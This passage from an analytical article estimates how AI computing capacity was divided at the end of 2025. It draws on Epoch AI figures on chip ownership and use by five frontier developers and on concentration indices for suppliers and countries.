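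Older figures for the same five companies are lower. In a newsletter, Epoch AI put their share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60% at the start of 2024. On 15 April 2026, Epoch AI (2026) corrected an error that had counted some of Oracle's chips twice and inflated the world total by about 5%. Removing 5% from the total would raise a two-thirds share to about 70%, so the correction probably explains most of the difference. However, Epoch doesn't attribute the difference to the correction, and its announcement of 6 April, before the correction, gives a share of over 70%. Either way, part of the apparent rise from 60% to 71% between the old and new figures is an artefact of the revision.

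The ownership series ends with 2025, and the market has changed quickly since then. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped TPUs with a capacity of 2 million H100e in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than half the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025. Google may not own all of those chips. In April, Epoch AI expected Anthropic to end up owning 10% to 20% of the TPUs made in 2026, but Anthropic's later public filing describes equipment leases, so someone else may own the chips.

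### Estimating use from power, spending and buildings

Compute use is harder to estimate than ownership because there is no sale to record. Epoch counts the chips available to a developer for research, training and inference, including idle ones.

The evidence is best for OpenAI, which disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025. By Epoch's figures, a megawatt can run about 690 H100s with their servers and networks, or enough of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to supply 1,210 H100e. OpenAI would have had 1.3 million H100e if all its chips were H100s and 2.3 million if they were all GB200s. Epoch estimates 1.74 million, assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling.

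Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its cloud spending, which was $16.3 billion in 2025. This gave 1.64 million H100e, close to the estimate based on power. The two methods differ more for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 H100e and the spending method gives 506,000, so their agreement for 2025 may be partly luck.

The main evidence for Anthropic's computing capacity is a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, but other evidence suggests the figure is reasonable. Amazon's data-centre campus in Indiana, which serves mainly or only Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e, and Anthropic rented many more chips elsewhere.

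Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and the question there is how much of Google's fleet it can use. Epoch's calculation has three steps:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 46% estimate of DeepMind's share is largely a guess. Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. But some of that half runs DeepMind's models for business customers, and some of the rest runs search and advertising. DeepMind's real share could be from a third to two-thirds.

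Meta presents the same difficulty, because it uses many of its chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch assumes that about half of Meta's operating chips serve Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI research division. For SpaceXAI, called xAI before SpaceX bought it, Epoch can mostly count the chips in two data-centre campuses near Memphis.

Epoch AI gives these estimates for the end of 2025. The last column shows the chips that each developer or its parent company owned:

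| Developer | Compute available, H100e | 90% interval | Chips owned, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | almost none |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 4.98 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | almost none |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 2.31 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | about 0.55 million |

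OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is well within the margin of error. SpaceXAI's fifth place is more certain, although its range overlaps slightly with Meta's. Epoch's documentation gives a somewhat higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000 H100e, which doesn't change the order.

### Less than half of the world's compute?

The five developers together had about 6.1 million H100e. In May 2026, before it published these estimates, Epoch AI concluded that the five probably had less than half of the world's AI compute. Whether that is right depends on how many of the world's chips were running.

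| World total, H100e | What it counts | The five developers' share |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million | All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 31% |
| 16 million | Chips in operation if installation takes three months | 38% |
| 12 million | Chips in operation if installation takes six months | 51% |

The first total is the wrong one to use because it includes chips still in warehouses, while the developers' figures cover only chips they could use. Epoch prefers the second total. CoreWeave reported that installation took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

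The 51% in the last row is too high, because the calculation mixes two assumptions about how long installation takes. Epoch's figures for DeepMind and Meta assume about three months. If installation took six months, Epoch's documentation suggests that about 55% of Google's chips and 62% of Meta's would have been in operation, instead of 69% and 74%. The five developers' total would then fall to about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million.

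The five developers' combined share is therefore still less than half, but only slightly if installation is slow. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including those chips could increase OpenAI's fleet by as much as a quarter, which would raise the combined share from 47% to about 51%. The estimates for each developer are also uncertain. If all five were at the top of their ranges, the developers would have 55% of the 16 million, though errors that large are unlikely to all go in the same direction.

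At least a third of the world's operating compute was probably used for something other than frontier AI, and the share may be closer to two-thirds. Some of it was used to recommend videos or run open-weight models, and some belonged to smaller developers.

The five developers' share has been growing. Their combined compute rose about fourfold in 2025, from roughly 1.5 million H100e, while the world's stock tripled. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic had 15% to 20% of operating compute. It illustrates, but does not forecast, what would happen if they kept growing a third faster than the total. Starting from 20%, they would have 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The use of compute could therefore become concentrated quickly even if more and more organisations were able to pay for a training run.

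### An index for five developers

The HHI for the five developers' compute is about 2,200, roughly the same as at the end of 2024. Their compute grew a great deal over that period, but their shares did not become much more unequal.

The index of about 2,200 can't be meaningfully compared with the 1,800 threshold that American agencies use, because five equal holders would already score 2,000. Epoch included only the five developers it believed had the most compute, and leaving out the rest raises the index. If Epoch added a sixth developer with 500,000 H100e, the index would fall to about 1,950, even though the original five would still have all their chips.

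The five developers each account for about 4% to 11% of the world's operating compute, and the squares of their shares add up to only about 325. The index for all users is higher, but nobody knows by how much because nobody has measured how the rest of the compute is divided. The index also depends on whether Google's advertising systems and DeepMind count as one user or two.

The 2,200 figure is more useful as a description of the five developers. About 4.5 developers of equal size would produce the same figure, so none of the five dominated the others at the end of 2025.

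### An expensive run and a small fleet

By the end of 2025, the year it released Grok 4, xAI had about a third as much compute as OpenAI. Judged by Grok 4's estimated training cost of $490 million, xAI would have ranked first among developers, or close to it.

OpenAI's larger number of customers explains only part of this. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and research in 2025, so it had roughly 870,000 H100e for research, 40% more than SpaceXAI's entire fleet. OpenAI's research chips could in theory have supplied Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours in 12 days, while SpaceXAI would have needed 17 days with every chip it had.

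Some of the gap exists because most recent models from xAI's competitors have no public cost estimate. The rest comes from how developers use their chips. A developer can use most of its research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024, without doing any single expensive training run.

Anthropic is the clearest contrast, because training Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost only a small fraction of the estimate for Grok 4. Yet Anthropic had about as much compute as xAI at the end of 2024 (209,000 and 203,000 H100e, respectively) and nearly twice as much as SpaceXAI a year later. Published training costs alone would have suggested that Anthropic had less.

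A developer's total spending on compute is a better guide to its access to compute than the cost of one training run, but it can also be misleading. Anthropic spent about 45% as much on compute as OpenAI in 2025, yet Epoch estimates that it had 68% as much compute at the end of the year.

Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have added most of its chips too late in the year to affect its annual bill much. It also uses many Trainium chips and TPUs, which may cost less to rent for the same performance. DeepMind, which uses Google's own chips, probably pays less still. Epoch thinks DeepMind's cost could be under $1 per H100e-hour, less than half the hourly rate on a one-year H100 contract in early 2026.

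### Renters with many chips, and owners with few models

OpenAI ranks first in compute use but would hardly appear on a list of chip owners, because it rents its chips. It can use those chips much as an owner would while its contracts last.

The ownership data also include companies that are missing from a list of expensive training runs. Microsoft is probably Nvidia's largest customer, and Amazon has large numbers of both Nvidia chips and its own. Both have AI laboratories, but Epoch AI considers those at Google and Meta much more advanced and presumes that they use much more compute. Microsoft and Amazon mostly rent their chips to others. If either kept more of them for its own models, it could become one of the largest trainers without buying more chips, once its customers' contracts allowed.

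SpaceX, by contrast, rents out some of its compute to other AI developers. By mid-2026 its Memphis data centres held about 1.4 million H100e, of which Anthropic was renting at least 280,000. Google also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs, or around 280,000 H100e, for $920 million a month from October. Counting SpaceX's chips in late 2026 would therefore greatly overstate the compute available to SpaceXAI.

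Google's contract to rent compute from SpaceX is surprising because Google owns more AI chips than any other company. The price works out to about $4.50 per H100e-hour, well above the usual H100 rent. Google presumably needed more chips than it could install in time, or had already promised too many of its own to customers. The largest owner of chips can therefore be short of compute while a competitor with a much smaller fleet has some to spare.

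### Concentration by supplier and by country

The concentration of AI also depends on which part of the industry one measures. Akimitsu compares the parts using the HHI, and finds that the index generally rises as one moves from models towards the materials and machines behind them:

| What the index measures | HHI |
|---|---|
| Developers, by number of frontier models released in 2025 | about 490 |
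| Model providers, by use on the platform OpenRouter | about 1,150 |
| Cloud companies, by revenue | 1,410 |
| Makers of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |

The first two figures probably make the market for models look more competitive than it is. A count of models gives a small model the same weight as one that took a hundred times the compute. OpenRouter lets customers switch easily between models from many companies, so its users are likely to spread their usage across more companies than ChatGPT users do. The figure for cloud companies is based on revenue rather than a count of installed chips, but it is consistent with the minimum of 1,150 that Epoch's ownership shares imply.

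Even if a hundred developers could afford a training run, their chips would all contain memory from the same three manufacturers.

Many separate developers compete to build frontier models, but nearly all of them are in China or the United States. Akimitsu groups the same models by their developers' nationality and finds that the index rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure could easily change because it covers only the 23 models released by July, but the index was already about 4,000 in 2025. Chinese organisations released 79 of that year's 164 models, American ones released 68, and the rest of the world released 17.

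China's share of AI chips is far smaller than its share of frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, or about 1 million H100e. This excludes smuggled chips, which could raise the share to as much as 13%, and chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, which nobody has counted. They would have had to rent a great many to bring China's share of compute near its 48% share of frontier models.

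Chinese developers may get more out of each chip, as DeepSeek seems to have done, and they may train smaller models. A country can release almost half of all frontier models, by Akimitsu's count, with a small share of the world's chips. Counting models is therefore no better than listing training costs as a way to measure who has the compute.
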